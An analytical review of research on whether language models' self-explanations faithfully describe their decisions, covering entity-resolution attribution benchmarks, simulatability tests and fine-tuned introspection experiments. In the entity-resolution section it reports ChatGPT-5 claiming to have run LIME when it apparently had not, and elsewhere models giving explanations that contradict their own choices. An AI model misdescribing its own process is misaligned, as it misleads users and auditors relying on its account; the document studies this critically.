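Paying 660 times as much for SHAP values as for self-explanations makes sense only if the SHAP values are more reliable. The best evidence that attribution methods can be more reliable comes from entity resolution, the task of deciding whether two database records describe the same thing. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B on ten datasets. Methods that re-run the model on altered records scored better than self-explanations on nearly every dataset, but used far more computation. Part of their advantage comes from how the researchers scored the explanations.

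### Two cameras

Suppose one shop lists "Model: Nikon D850, Sensor: Full-frame CMOS" and another lists "Model: Nikon D750, Sensor: CMOS". These are different cameras, so the right answer is "no match". An explanation can score whole fields or single words. At word level, it might give "D850" a score of 0.8, "D750" 0.6 and "Full-frame" 0.1. A counterfactual explanation might change "D850" to "D750", which should make the model answer "match".

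Each model gave its answer, its scores and its edited pair in one reply. The researchers used three prompts: one described the task and the output format, a second also asked for step-by-step reasoning, and a third added ten worked examples with explanations, five of them matches. None of the prompts said how to calculate the scores. Teofili and colleagues argue that if they had prescribed a method, they would have measured how well a model follows a procedure, not how well it explains itself. But without a prescribed method, a model may answer a different question from the one the researchers test, as with the explanation that includes "great" but omits "superb".

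Seven of the datasets are standard collections of products, beers and restaurants, which the models may have seen in training. Two more contain books and car parts invented by a separate language model, Mistral Nemo. The tenth, FakER, is a deliberate worst case with 105 text fields per record, so explaining one pair means scoring 210 fields.

### LEMON, CERTA and MINUN

Three methods built for record pairs served as the comparison. Barlaug's *LEMON* (2021) adapts LIME, which has trouble with pairs for two reasons: the effect of deleting a word such as "D850" depends on what the other record contains, and two records that already differ will usually still differ after losing a few words, so deletion reveals little about why the model predicted "no match". LEMON explains one record at a time while holding the other fixed, and it also tests the effect of adding words from one record to the other.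 It calculates the scores as LIME does.

*Effective Explanations for Entity Resolution Models* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2022) introduced CERTA, which replaces values with real ones from other records. To explain why the model does not match the two Nikons, CERTA searches the first shop's catalogue for a record the model does match with the D750. It then copies that record's fields into the D850 record in different combinations. Suppose copying the model name changes the answer to "match", copying the sensor does not, and copying both does. A field's score is the share of the combinations that change the answer in which it appears. The model name is in both, so it scores 1, and the sensor is in one, so it scores 1/2.

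A field that has no effect always scores 1/2, because every successful combination without it has a matching one that includes it. CERTA's scores are therefore useful for ranking fields, but their absolute size can mislead, since 1/2 looks high for a field that made no difference. CERTA repeats the procedure with many other records and pools the results. For a counterfactual, it finds the sets of fields that change the answer most often when copied together and chooses the smallest, which here is the model name alone.

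The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of fields, so CERTA assumes that if copying some fields changes the answer, copying more will change it too. In the 2022 tests, this cut the average number of combinations tested per copied record from 6 to about 3 for records with three fields, and from 510 to about 45 for records with nine. The assumption was wrong for 1% to 4% of the skipped combinations. Teofili and colleagues used 100 copied records for each explanation, which comes to about 300 calls for three fields and 4,500 for nine. Finding the records to copy from takes further calls.

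MINUN, by Wang and Li (2022), produces only counterfactuals. It searches through ways to turn one record into the other by inserting, deleting and replacing words, and looks for the shortest sequence of edits that changes the model's answer. For the two Nikons, replacing one word might be enough.

### Faithfulness and validity scores

To score faithfulness, Teofili and colleagues removed the top 10%, 20%, 33%, 50%, 70% and 90% of features from every pair, in the order that the explanation ranked them. After each removal, they measured the model's accuracy as an F1 score against the true labels:

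F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of matches the model found, FP the number of pairs it wrongly called matches, and FN the number of matches it missed. The faithfulness score is the area under the curve of F1 against the fraction of features removed. A lower score is better because F1 should drop sharply early on if the explanation ranked the decisive features first.

Counterfactuals get a validity score, which is the share of edited pairs that change the model's answer.

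The table gives the average faithfulness scores over the ten datasets.

| Model and features scored | Self-explanation, plain prompt | Self-explanation, step by step | Self-explanation, worked examples | LEMON | CERTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5, fields | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| ChatGPT-5, words | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet, fields | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
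| Claude 4.6 Sonnet, words | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fields | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, words | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

Self-explanations average between 0.13 and 0.32, while LEMON and CERTA always average below 0.1. The attribution methods exceed 0.1 on some datasets, mainly FakER, where LEMON reached 0.35 on ChatGPT-5's answers. The highest self-explanation average, 0.32, depends heavily on Llama's score of 0.90 on restaurant records with the step-by-step prompt. Llama scored 0.10 and 0.04 on those records with the other two prompts. Without restaurants, the 0.32 average would be 0.25.

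The models' own counterfactuals were also less reliable than those from MINUN and CERTA. On average, the models' edits changed the answer in 71% to 83% of cases when they edited fields and in 62% to 78% when they edited words. MINUN averaged 84% to 91% for fields and 81% to 90% for words. CERTA scored 100% on every dataset.

Some of the published scores repeat in ways that are hard to explain except as copying errors. For Llama, all 40 faithfulness scores for the attribution and hybrid methods are the same for fields as for words. The 40 scores for Claude's fields are identical to those for ChatGPT-5's words. ChatGPT-5 and Llama also have the same 30 validity scores for their own edits to fields. At least some rows of the table may describe the wrong model or the wrong kind of feature. The attribution methods still lead in every set of scores that isn't a duplicate.

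### Rankings that change with the prompt

If a self-explanation reports a stable basis for an answer, rewording the request should not change it much. Teofili and colleagues compared the rankings of fields from each pair of prompts using Kendall's tau. Leaving ties aside, this is

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

where C is the number of pairs of fields that both rankings put in the same order and D is the number they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

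ChatGPT-5 ranked the fields most consistently across prompts, with an average tau between 0.61 and 0.66 depending on which prompts were compared. Claude averaged between 0.31 and 0.37. A tau of 0.31 means that two rankings agree on the order of about 66% of pairs of fields, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. On watches, Claude's rankings from the plain prompt and the worked examples were almost unrelated, with a tau of 0.09. Llama's rankings agreed well between the step-by-step prompt and the worked examples (0.66) but poorly between the plain prompt and either of the others (0.29 and 0.41).

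Some of this variation may be legitimate, since a model may decide on a different basis under each prompt. Running CERTA under each prompt and comparing its rankings would show how much the basis changed. Without that comparison, the low agreement is a reason to be cautious about any single self-explanation, but it does not show which ones are wrong.

Changing the prompt also had little effect on how faithful Claude's explanations were. Of 12 comparisons between prompts for Claude, covering faithfulness and validity, only two showed a statistically significant difference. So very different rankings got similar scores, as in the ChatGPT experiment on film reviews.

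The models' word-level and field-level self-explanations also disagreed. The researchers averaged each field's word scores and compared the resulting ranking of fields with the one the model gave directly. The average tau was between 0.02 and 0.09. CERTA's agreement was higher but still low, at 0.15 for ChatGPT-5, 0.21 for Llama and 0.35 for Claude. Averaging may partly explain the low agreement. For example, a ten-word title with one decisive word scoring 0.8 and nine words scoring 0 averages 0.08, less than a field of two unimportant words scoring 0.1 each.

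Another check compared each model's attribution scores with its own counterfactual edits. If a model scores one field highest, its edit should change that field. The fields that ChatGPT-5 edited held 72% to 78% of its total attribution score, compared with 49% for CERTA on the same model. The share was 28% to 43% for Claude and 6% to 34% for Llama. The paper's discussion describes Claude as the most consistent of the three on this check, which these figures contradict. On a stricter measure, the share of edited fields that were among the top-ranked ones, ChatGPT-5 reached 32% to 37%, compared with 76% for CERTA. So the abstract's claim that self-explanations are poorly aligned with counterfactual evidence holds for Llama and Claude, but for ChatGPT-5 it depends on the measure.

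### What the models said about their scores

In a longer version of the paper, Teofili and colleagues continued the conversation after each explanation and asked the model for a precise, formula-level description of how it had produced its scores and edits. They collected 20 replies from each model, half about invented books and half about invented car parts.

ChatGPT-5 usually wrote that it had run LIME. It cited the formula that LIME uses to weight altered copies and described its scores as the coefficients of the fitted linear formula. In several replies, though, it described the numbers as "illustrative placeholders" or wrote that they came from a rule of thumb. It almost certainly had not run LIME, because it produced its scores in a single reply, without the repeated runs that LIME needs.

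Claude described a simple rule inspired by LIME and said it had not run LIME itself. The rule gives positive scores to fields on which the records disagree and negative scores to fields on which they agree, with larger numbers for fields that usually distinguish one product from another. Claude gave the same account for all 20 records. Llama described methods that varied from record to record, including word similarity, numerical differences, alphabetical distance and versions of LIME and SHAP.

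Teofili and colleagues conclude that self-explanations are unreliable because the models cannot carry out a principled procedure. The replies do show that ChatGPT-5's description of its own method cannot be trusted. But a model could correctly report which field decided its answer without running LIME, just as a person can give a true reason without fitting a regression. Claude was more candid about its method, but its scores were not clearly more faithful. The two models' averages are close, and ChatGPT-5's are lower in three of the six combinations of prompt and feature type.

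Claude's description is itself a self-explanation and might also be wrong. It would be easy to check, because the rule predicts the sign of every score Claude had just given, but the researchers analysed the replies only qualitatively.

### Ellmer

Ellmer, the hybrid method that Teofili and colleagues propose, uses self-explanations to choose which features to test and an attribution method to test them. It has five steps:

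1. Ask the model to explain its answer under each of the three prompts.
2. Take the top k features from each explanation, where k is half the number of fields, or five if the features are words.
3. Keep the k features that appear most often across the three lists.
4. Add up the attribution scores of those features. If the total is not above 0.5, increase k and try again.
5. Run CERTA, LEMON or MINUN, changing only the features on the list.

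The camera pair has four fields, two in each record, so k is 2. Suppose two of the explanations list both model names first, and the third lists "Nikon D850" and "Full-frame CMOS". The two model names then appear most often. If their scores are 0.7 and 0.6, the total passes the threshold, and CERTA tests only the model names.

The saving grows with the number of fields in the record. A record with nine fields gives CERTA 510 combinations to consider for each record it copies from. If the list contains five of those fields, 31 remain.

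Ellmer's average faithfulness scores were 0.03 to 0.06 when it used CERTA for testing, compared with 0.03 to 0.04 for CERTA alone. When it used LEMON, they were 0.09 to 0.10, compared with 0.06 to 0.09 for LEMON alone. The full attribution methods performed slightly better, and the difference was statistically significant.

These results also count in favour of self-explanations. Ellmer never tests a field that is missing from the model's list, so it could not score this well if the models regularly left out the decisive fields. On camera records, which average 229 words, Ellmer starts from only five words. Its word-level score with CERTA on Claude's answers was still 0.04, against 0.03 for CERTA alone and 0.12 for Claude's best self-explanation. The models seem able to find roughly the right features but order them badly. A comparison with random lists of the same length would help confirm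 this, particularly for short records, where a random half of the fields will often include the decisive one.

Teofili and colleagues give two different figures for the savings. In the abstract, they report that Ellmer reduces cost by up to an order of magnitude, or at most tenfold. In the results section, they report that it uses one to two orders of magnitude fewer tokens than the attribution methods, or 10 to 100 times fewer. If CERTA used 100,000 tokens on one pair, Ellmer would use at least 10,000 according to the abstract, and between 1,000 and 10,000 according to the results. Only a tenfold saving is consistent with both. Ellmer always uses more tokens than a single self-explanation, because it begins by requesting three of them.

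### Accuracy against true labels

The faithfulness score measures how fast the model's F1 falls, not how often its answers change, and F1 ignores correct "no match" answers. Suppose a dataset has 100 pairs, of which 20 are matches. The model finds 18 of them and wrongly matches 2 other pairs, so its F1 is 36 / (36 + 2 + 2) = 0.9. After the first removal, it answers "no match" to everything, and F1 falls to 0. The explanations get a nearly perfect score although only 20 answers changed, and the explanations for the other 80 pairs could have been random.

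Explanations of non-matches can affect the score only if removing features makes the model call two different things a match. This might happen with the two Nikons, whose records look much more alike without "D850" and "D750". It might not happen if the model answers "no match" whenever it lacks evidence. The score therefore depends mostly on how well an explanation identifies the features that support a match.

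An explanation can score worse for correctly identifying the cause of a mistake. If the model wrongly matches the two Nikons because both records contain "Nikon", removing that word may lead it to the right answer. This raises accuracy and therefore the area under the curve, which worsens the explanation's score.

Baseline accuracy also differs between models. Before any removals, Llama's F1 on the camera records was 0.62 and ChatGPT-5's was 0.97, so Llama's curve started lower. This makes comparisons between models unreliable, but it matters less when comparing explanation methods on the same model and dataset, because they start from about the same accuracy.

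Claude's account of its scores suggests that their signs may also make its explanations look less faithful than they are. Suppose two records both say "Nikon D850" but list slightly different prices. Under Claude's rule, the model names would get large negative scores because they agree, and the prices would get small positive ones. The test removes the fields with the highest scores first, so it would delete the prices and leave the model names. The answer would stay "match", and Claude's explanation would look unfaithful even though it had correctly given the model name the most weight. If Claude did follow this rule, ranking its scores by absolute value would improve its results. Worked examples might also help by showing the model which sign to use.

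### Explanations of right and wrong answers

Teofili and colleagues also scored explanations of right and wrong answers separately. With the plain prompt, the faithfulness score of Claude's self-explanations was 0.47 lower (better) when its answer was right. The difference was 0.48 with the step-by-step prompt and 0.09 with worked examples. It was at most 0.05 for ChatGPT-5 and Llama, and close to 0 for CERTA and Ellmer. The researchers suggest that models may invent justifications after the fact, and that difficult pairs may produce both wrong answers and less coherent explanations.

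If this is right, it is a serious weakness, because wrong answers are often the ones that most need explaining. But the result is hard to interpret because the score is based on true labels. Among wrong answers alone, the model has no correct matches, so F1 starts at 0. If removing the named features changes nothing, F1 stays at 0, which counts as perfect faithfulness. The faithfulness score can get worse only if the removals turn missed matches into correct ones, which would mean the named features had contributed to the mistakes.

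Under the published definition, Claude's poor score on wrong answers would therefore be evidence that its explanations had found the cause. To support their reading, the researchers would need a different score for this comparison, such as one based on changes from the model's own answer, but they do not describe one. CERTA's good result has the same problem, because an explanation that had no effect on the wrong answers would also score well on them.

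The validity scores avoid this problem because they count changes in the model's own answer. They show no clear pattern for Claude. With the plain prompt, its counterfactuals worked 12 percentage points less often for right answers than for wrong ones, but they worked 13 points more often with the step-by-step prompt and 11 points more often with worked examples.

### How much of the gap survives

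CERTA has perfect validity because it tries combinations until some of them change the model's answer and reports only those. Its validity therefore doesn't measure how well it captures the model's behavior. Teofili and colleagues left validity out of their 2022 comparison for this reason, noting that CERTA produces working counterfactuals "by construction".

MINUN also searches by running the model, but it gives a more informative comparison because it doesn't always succeed. With worked examples in the prompt, the models' own edits were 3 to 12 percentage points less likely than MINUN's to change the answer. Much of this gap could be because MINUN can try again, while the models had only one attempt at each edit. If ChatGPT-5 could retry, as Randl and colleagues suggest, its 81% success rate for fields would rise to 96% after two independent attempts, or somewhat less if it kept failing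 on the same pairs.

More of the gap in faithfulness remains. LEMON and the self-explanations are scored with the same test on the same data, so flaws in the score don't automatically favour LEMON. But its lead depends on the prompt and on FakER, where a model has to write 210 field scores in one reply. With worked examples and without FakER, LEMON's average lead is between 0.04 and 0.11, depending on the model and on whether the features are fields or words. The smallest lead is over ChatGPT-5's field scores, which average 0.09 against LEMON's 0.05 (lower is better). The two tie at 0.04 on the Amazon and Google product listings, and ChatGPT-5 is slightly ahead on the invented books, at 0.06 against 0.07.

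CERTA's lead is larger. On the same nine datasets, it averages 0.01 for ChatGPT-5's fields. Some of this lead comes from the same advantage occlusion had on film reviews, since CERTA ranks fields by whether replacing them changes the answer, and the test then removes them. But replacing a value is a different change from deleting it, and CERTA never uses the true labels, so the similarity between CERTA and the test is unlikely to account for the whole lead.

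The results therefore support using an attribution method, or Ellmer, to identify which features led a model to declare a match. They are much weaker evidence about why a model rejected a pair or made a mistake. Counting how often the model's own answer changes, separately for matches and non-matches, would provide most of the missing evidence. Adding random rankings would show whether a self-explanation that scores 0.15 is nearly as good as LEMON or barely better than chance.

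## Which explanations help predict a model's next answer

Another way to test an explanation is to check whether it helps people predict the model's next answer, a property researchers call simulatability. If a model refuses a loan and the explanation is that the applicant's income is too low, that should help a reader predict the model's answer for a similar applicant with a higher income. The test compares the reader's prediction with the model's actual answer, so it doesn't require removing words from the input or having a list of correct features.

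Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used this test to compare attributions with self-explanations. They put both into plain sentences and gave them to a judge, a second language model that had to predict the first model's answer to another question. Reasoning the first model wrote before its answer helped the judge most, followed by sentences selected by an attribution method. Explanations written after the answer helped little. But much of the benefit probably came from facts about the text rather than information about the model.

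### Two questions about one passage

The questions came from SQuAD 2.0, a collection of questions that crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia passages. Some have no answer in the passage. Hong and Roth made 1,204 pairs, each with two randomly chosen questions about the same passage. According to one passage, the Islamic State proclaimed itself a caliphate in 2014. The first question is what it proclaimed itself in 2015, which the passage does not include, and the follow-up is what type of group it is.

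Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B answered both questions, writing "NA" if they found no answer. The judge, GPT-5 mini, then predicted each model's answer to the follow-up in two phases:

1. The judge saw the first question, the model's answer to it, and the follow-up.
2. The judge saw the same material and an explanation of the model's first answer.

The gain is the judge's accuracy in the second phase minus its accuracy in the first. Exact match, the stricter of two scoring rules, counts a prediction as correct only if it is identical to the model's answer after minor clean-up. The judge has to predict the model's answer, even if that answer is wrong.

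### How MExGen ranks sentences and words

The attributions came from MExGen, which Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*. Attribution methods need a number that changes when part of the input disappears, but these models write text. MExGen can use the average log probability of the original answer's tokens:

S(x) = (1/ℓ) Σ log p(y(t) | earlier answer tokens, x)

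Here x is the altered input, y(t) is token t of the original answer, and ℓ is the number of tokens in that answer. If the answer has two tokens, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, S is −0.16. If hiding one sentence lowers the probabilities to 0.1 and 0.4, S falls to −1.61, a drop of 1.45. When a provider hides token probabilities, MExGen can instead measure how similar the new answer is to the original.

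Hong and Roth used L-SHAP, which approximates Shapley values by hiding a sentence together with different combinations of its near neighbours. With one neighbour on each side, there are four combinations, and the model runs on each with and without the sentence. This takes at most eight runs per sentence, or 160 for a passage of 20 sentences, compared with 1,048,576 for exact Shapley values. L-SHAP misses interactions between distant sentences. If two sentences far apart each fully supported the answer on its own, both would score 0, as under occlusion.

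After ranking the sentences, Hong and Roth ran the method again on the words of the top sentence. They inserted the results into fixed phrases, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". In another version, GPT-4o mini rewrote the top sentence and word as a more fluent explanation.

### The gains

The table gives the gain in exact match, in percentage points. In the last column, DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5 mini as the judge of Llama's answers.

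| Explanation | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | Llama, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 3.9 |
| Top word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| Top sentence and top word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o mini's rewriting | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Explanation after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| Reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 | 17.9 |

With Llama's reasoning, 332 of the judge's 1,204 predictions changed from wrong to right and 43 from right to wrong, a net gain of 289. With its top words, 58 changed from wrong to right and 62 from right to wrong. It is unsurprising that the top words didn't help, since knowing that the most important word was "Arthur" gives a judge almost nothing to apply to another question.

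To check whether any sentences would have helped as much, Hong and Roth gave the judge random sentences from Llama's passages. The average gain was 4.5 points, compared with 16.9 for the sentences MExGen chose, so MExGen's ranking mattered, at least with this judge. With DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, the gain from the top sentences was only 3.9 points, and they give no random baseline for comparison.

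The wording of the explanations also seems to have affected the score more than it should. The explanation with both the top sentence and the top word contains everything in the sentence explanation, yet its gain for Llama was about half as large. Since adding a word removes no information, at least part of the score must depend on how the judge responds to phrasing.

### A judge without the passage

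Hong and Roth define the judge's input as including the passage, but their published prompts contain only the questions, the model's answer and the explanation. One of their examples also suggests that the passage was missing. The judge first predicted 1890 for a question about when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, founded in 1263, so a judge who could read it would be unlikely to predict 1890. After seeing the model's reasoning, which included this mismatch, the judge correctly changed its prediction to "NA".

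If the judge could not read the passage, any explanation that quoted it would help, whether or not it described the model accurately. This would explain why whole sentences helped so much more than words, and why GPT-4o mini's rewriting, which kept the facts relevant to the first question and dropped others, did poorly. For example, one top sentence says that Arthur Woolf invented a method in 1804 and patented an engine in 1805. The rewritten version mentions only the patent, so it would not help with a follow-up question about the invention.

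A good attribution method will usually select the sentence that contains the answer, and that sentence may also answer the follow-up question. The sentence most similar to the first question would be a stricter baseline than random sentences, and an analyst could find it without running the model.

In another test, Hong and Roth trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, to imitate each of the three models. One copy learned only from the answers, and another also learned from the explanations. For the follow-up, both copies had the passage but no explanation of the first answer. Training on attributions changed accuracy by between −1.0 and +0.2 points, so the gains from top sentences disappeared. Training on reasoning still added 15.3 points for Llama and 3.3 for Mistral. Part of this gain may come from better reading skills, since the small model had learned to reason about passages.

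### Reasoning before the answer

Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can influence that answer, which an explanation written afterwards cannot do. For example, a model that first writes that the passage gives a date of 2014, not 2015, is more likely to answer "NA". However, a model can also write reasoning that has no effect on its answer.

This influence doesn't directly account for the 24-point gain, because the judge had to predict the answer to a different question. The reasoning could help with that question by giving facts from the passage or by showing a tendency of the model, such as how often it answers "NA". The reasoning was only slightly longer than the explanations written afterwards (for Llama, an average of 31 words against 26), so length alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

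Hong and Roth separated the two kinds of information by giving the judge one model's reasoning and asking it to predict another model's answers. Llama's reasoning improved the judge's predictions by 24.0 points for Llama's own answers and by an average of 18.2 points for the other two models' answers. Some models' answers may be easier to predict than others, so a fairer comparison keeps the answers fixed and varies which model supplies the reasoning.

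| Answers to predict | Llama's reasoning | Mistral's reasoning | Qwen's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's | 24.0 | 19.0 | 22.8 |
| Mistral's | 16.3 | 18.4 | 17.4 |
| Qwen's | 20.1 | 21.8 | 22.3 |

Each model's own reasoning was the most helpful for predicting its answers, improving predictions by 21.5 points on average, compared with 19.6 for other models' reasoning. About nine tenths of the benefit was available from a model that had no access to the one under study. Even the remaining two points may not reflect self-knowledge, because the other model may have given a different first answer, and its reasoning would then have contradicted the answer shown to the judge.

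Reasoning loses its advantage over explanations written after the answer when there is no passage. An earlier study, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), used yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. The weaker of two judges gained 30.2 points from reasoning and 31.5 from later explanations. The stronger judge gained 14.9 and 15.6. The studies differ in other ways, but this result is consistent with the reasoning about SQuAD passages having helped mainly by quoting them.

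### Follow-ups that test the same decision

Two questions about a passage can depend on different sentences, so a faithful explanation of the first answer may be irrelevant to the second. Mayne and colleagues avoided this problem by using tables, where a follow-up could be the same kind of case with one or two fields changed. They turned rows about patients, employees and other subjects into short descriptions, and took the follow-ups from real rows of the same table. Five language models, four of them also among the 18 studied, predicted the answers and could read both cases in full.

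The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 72.5% to 82.1%, about 35% of the possible improvement. Across the 18 models, this share ranged from 11% to 37%.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. Normalized gain was 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher with a model's own explanations, depending on the model family. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized the employee's short time at the company, while Claude's listed several factors, including low salary. The two models gave different answers about a similar employee with more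 education and a longer time at the company. All five predictors were right when they had the model's own explanation and wrong when they had the other model's.

This is better evidence than the SQuAD result that the explanations contain information about the model, because the answers matched and no passage was missing. But other models' explanations still produced 88% to 95% of the gain. The small remainder doesn't require introspection, because a model that associates short employment with leaving will tend to use that association in its predictions and mention it in its explanations without observing its own processing.

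When the full case was visible, reasoning also no longer had an advantage. For the Qwen 3 models, the explanations in the final reply had higher gains than the reasoning that preceded them. Mayne and colleagues suggest that the length of the reasoning may have made its useful part harder to find. The reasoning averaged 722 words, compared with 135 for the explanations.

Some explanations can be badly wrong even when explanations improve predictions on average. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were reversed, it chose to swerve, contrary to that principle. Depending on the model, all five predictors gave the wrong answer after seeing about 6% to 15% of explanations, though some of those predictions might have been wrong without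 any explanation.

### People gained confidence but little accuracy

Unlike their SQuAD study, Hong and Roth's study of general-knowledge questions used human judges. The 28 participants predicted GPT-4's answers to 50 sets of follow-up questions. Their accuracy was 61.4% without explanations and 63.4% with them, a difference of about 14 correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be due to chance. The participants' average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

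Persuasive explanations made some participants less accurate at predicting the model's answers. One participant had predicted an answer correctly, but then read an explanation comparing mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and wrongly concluded that the model would call police work dangerous.

The language-model judges gained 15 to 31 points on average in that study, so their gains are a poor guide to how much people benefit. On the questions people answered, the judge's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random yes-or-no guesses. The judges could also decline to guess, so some of their gain may have come from guessing more often.

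### High scores without faithfulness

Simulatability tests avoid the broken fragments that removal tests produce, but a judge who knows the correct answer can predict the model's answer with little help from the explanation.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, tested whether explanations help a judge predict a model's answers in text classification. They chose equal numbers of test cases that the model got right and wrong, so a judge that always gave the correct label would score 50%. On several datasets, judges that saw only the task description and label names scored above 70%, which means they must have matched the model on at least 40% of its mistakes. Attributions, free-text explanations and descriptions of the model's internal concepts usually added little to the judges' accuracy.

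Replacing the labels with neutral codes created a different problem. If "surgeon" becomes "Class_0", an explanation that contains the word "surgeon" reveals what the code means. Poché and colleagues wrote deliberately empty explanations that only named the predicted class, and these beat all the other concept explanations. Sun avoids this leak by testing simulatability only on words taken from the input, which excludes free-text explanations.

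One of Hong and Roth's examples shows how knowing the right answer can lead a judge to mispredict the model's answer. The follow-up question asked who was thought to have killed Tugh Temür. According to the reasoning the judge received, El Temür had supposedly poisoned someone else, Kusala. This seems to have improved the judge's understanding of the passage. The judge changed its prediction from "El Temür" to "NA", which was apparently the right answer, but the model had answered "El Temür".

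Reporting gains separately for follow-ups that the model got wrong would help distinguish information about the passage from information about the model. This is because facts about the passage mostly help a judge predict correct answers, and predicting a mistake usually requires knowing something about the model. Poché and colleagues similarly recommend using more cases the model gets wrong, along with several judges and a baseline that only leaks the label.

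### Sufficiency depends on the other inputs

In *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026) replace the outside judge with the model itself. They criticize two common tests of free-text explanations. In a targeted test, the researcher adds a hint to a question, such as "the answer is A", and checks whether the model mentions the hint if it changes its answer. This test can detect only the failures the researcher thought to look for. In an attribution test, the researcher computes feature scores for the answer and for the explanation and compares them. This comparison doesn't evaluate what the explanation says.

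Their alternative extends sufficiency from lists of words to free text. An explanation is sufficient if it contains enough information to account for the model's output. They prove that if the output can vary among inputs that share an explanation, the explanation may be sufficient for one distribution of inputs and insufficient for another. For example, "the review contains 'great'" might account for nearly every label in a collection of sincere reviews, but not in one full of sarcasm. A simulatability score also depends on the inputs, because the researcher chooses the follow-ups.

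Nguyen and colleagues let the model supply the inputs:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. From the explanation, the model writes other inputs that could have led to it.
3. The model answers those inputs, and the researcher compares the outputs with the original one.

Explanations were generally insufficient even though the model wrote the new inputs itself, and larger or more accurate models did little better. This is consistent with the gains that Mayne and colleagues found, because an explanation can raise a predictor's accuracy from 72.5% to 82.1% and still leave out much of what determines the answer. The procedure may be open to leakage, because if an explanation states the answer, the model could use it to write new inputs with the same answer.

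### From prediction to action

In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen and colleagues set simulatability aside because they see it as rooted in faithfulness and plausibility. They argue that researchers should measure actionability in addition to faithfulness, meaning whether an explanation helps people make better-informed decisions. Faithfulness still matters because people can't safely act on an unfaithful explanation. The participants who became much more confident but barely more accurate illustrate that danger.

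The objections to existing faithfulness tests also apply partly to simulatability. A model may answer the same input differently on different runs, or change its answer because of a comma, so a judge can make a wrong prediction even if the explanation was accurate. Mayne and colleagues estimated the effect of randomness by running two models repeatedly. A predictor that always knew the most likely answer would have reached a normalized gain of 78% for Qwen3 32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 35% for the real predictors. Randomness therefore explains less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

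Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating self-explanations as arguments for people to evaluate. A medical model could present the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. Even if those arguments played no part in the model's answer, the doctor can check them against the patient's records. An auditor investigating why a model rejected an applicant cannot rely on such arguments, because a sound argument for the rejection may not describe what caused it.

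## Models trained on known decision weights

Most of the experiments so far had to score explanations without knowing what the model had based its answers on. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, avoided this problem by training GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between products according to randomly assigned numerical preferences. They then asked the models to state those preferences. The stated numbers were moderately accurate, and training on examples of accurate reports made them more accurate.

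### One hundred imaginary customers

Plunkett and colleagues used 100 characters, each with one kind of purchase to make. Macbeth always chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The two options in a choice differed on the same five attributes every time. For each character, the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and 100, and the character preferred the option with the higher score:

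score = Σ w(i) x(i)

Here w(i) is the weight of attribute i, and x(i) is the option's value on that attribute, rescaled from 0 to 1. A character with weights of 80 for floor area, −40 for noise and 10 for ceiling height wants a large, quiet condo and cares little about ceiling height.

The models learned these preferences through fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on new examples. The researchers supplied 50 choices per character, or 5,000 in all. Each example gave two options and the one the character preferred, but not the decision weights.

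The researchers then had each model make 50 new choices per character and used these to estimate the weights it was using. In ten further prompts per character, they showed the model a pair of options and asked it to rate, without stating its choice, how heavily it had weighted each attribute on a scale from −100 to 100. They took the average of the ten answers for each attribute as the reported weight.

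A model could not work out the planted weights from common sense. Macbeth's weight for floor area, for example, was as likely to be negative as positive, even though most people want a larger condo. The model also could not infer the weights from its own choices, because every choice and every report took place in a separate context window (the text a model can see when it answers). The information therefore had to come from the changes fine-tuning had made inside the model.

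Common sense could still have helped the models guess their weights if the fine-tuning had only partly worked, for example if a model had kept some of its original preference for large condos. To check this, Plunkett and colleagues asked the original models the same questions and compared their answers with the weights that the fine-tuned models used.

| Correlation between | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
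|---|---|---|
| Planted weights and used weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Reported weights and used weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Original model's reports and used weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reported and used weights, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

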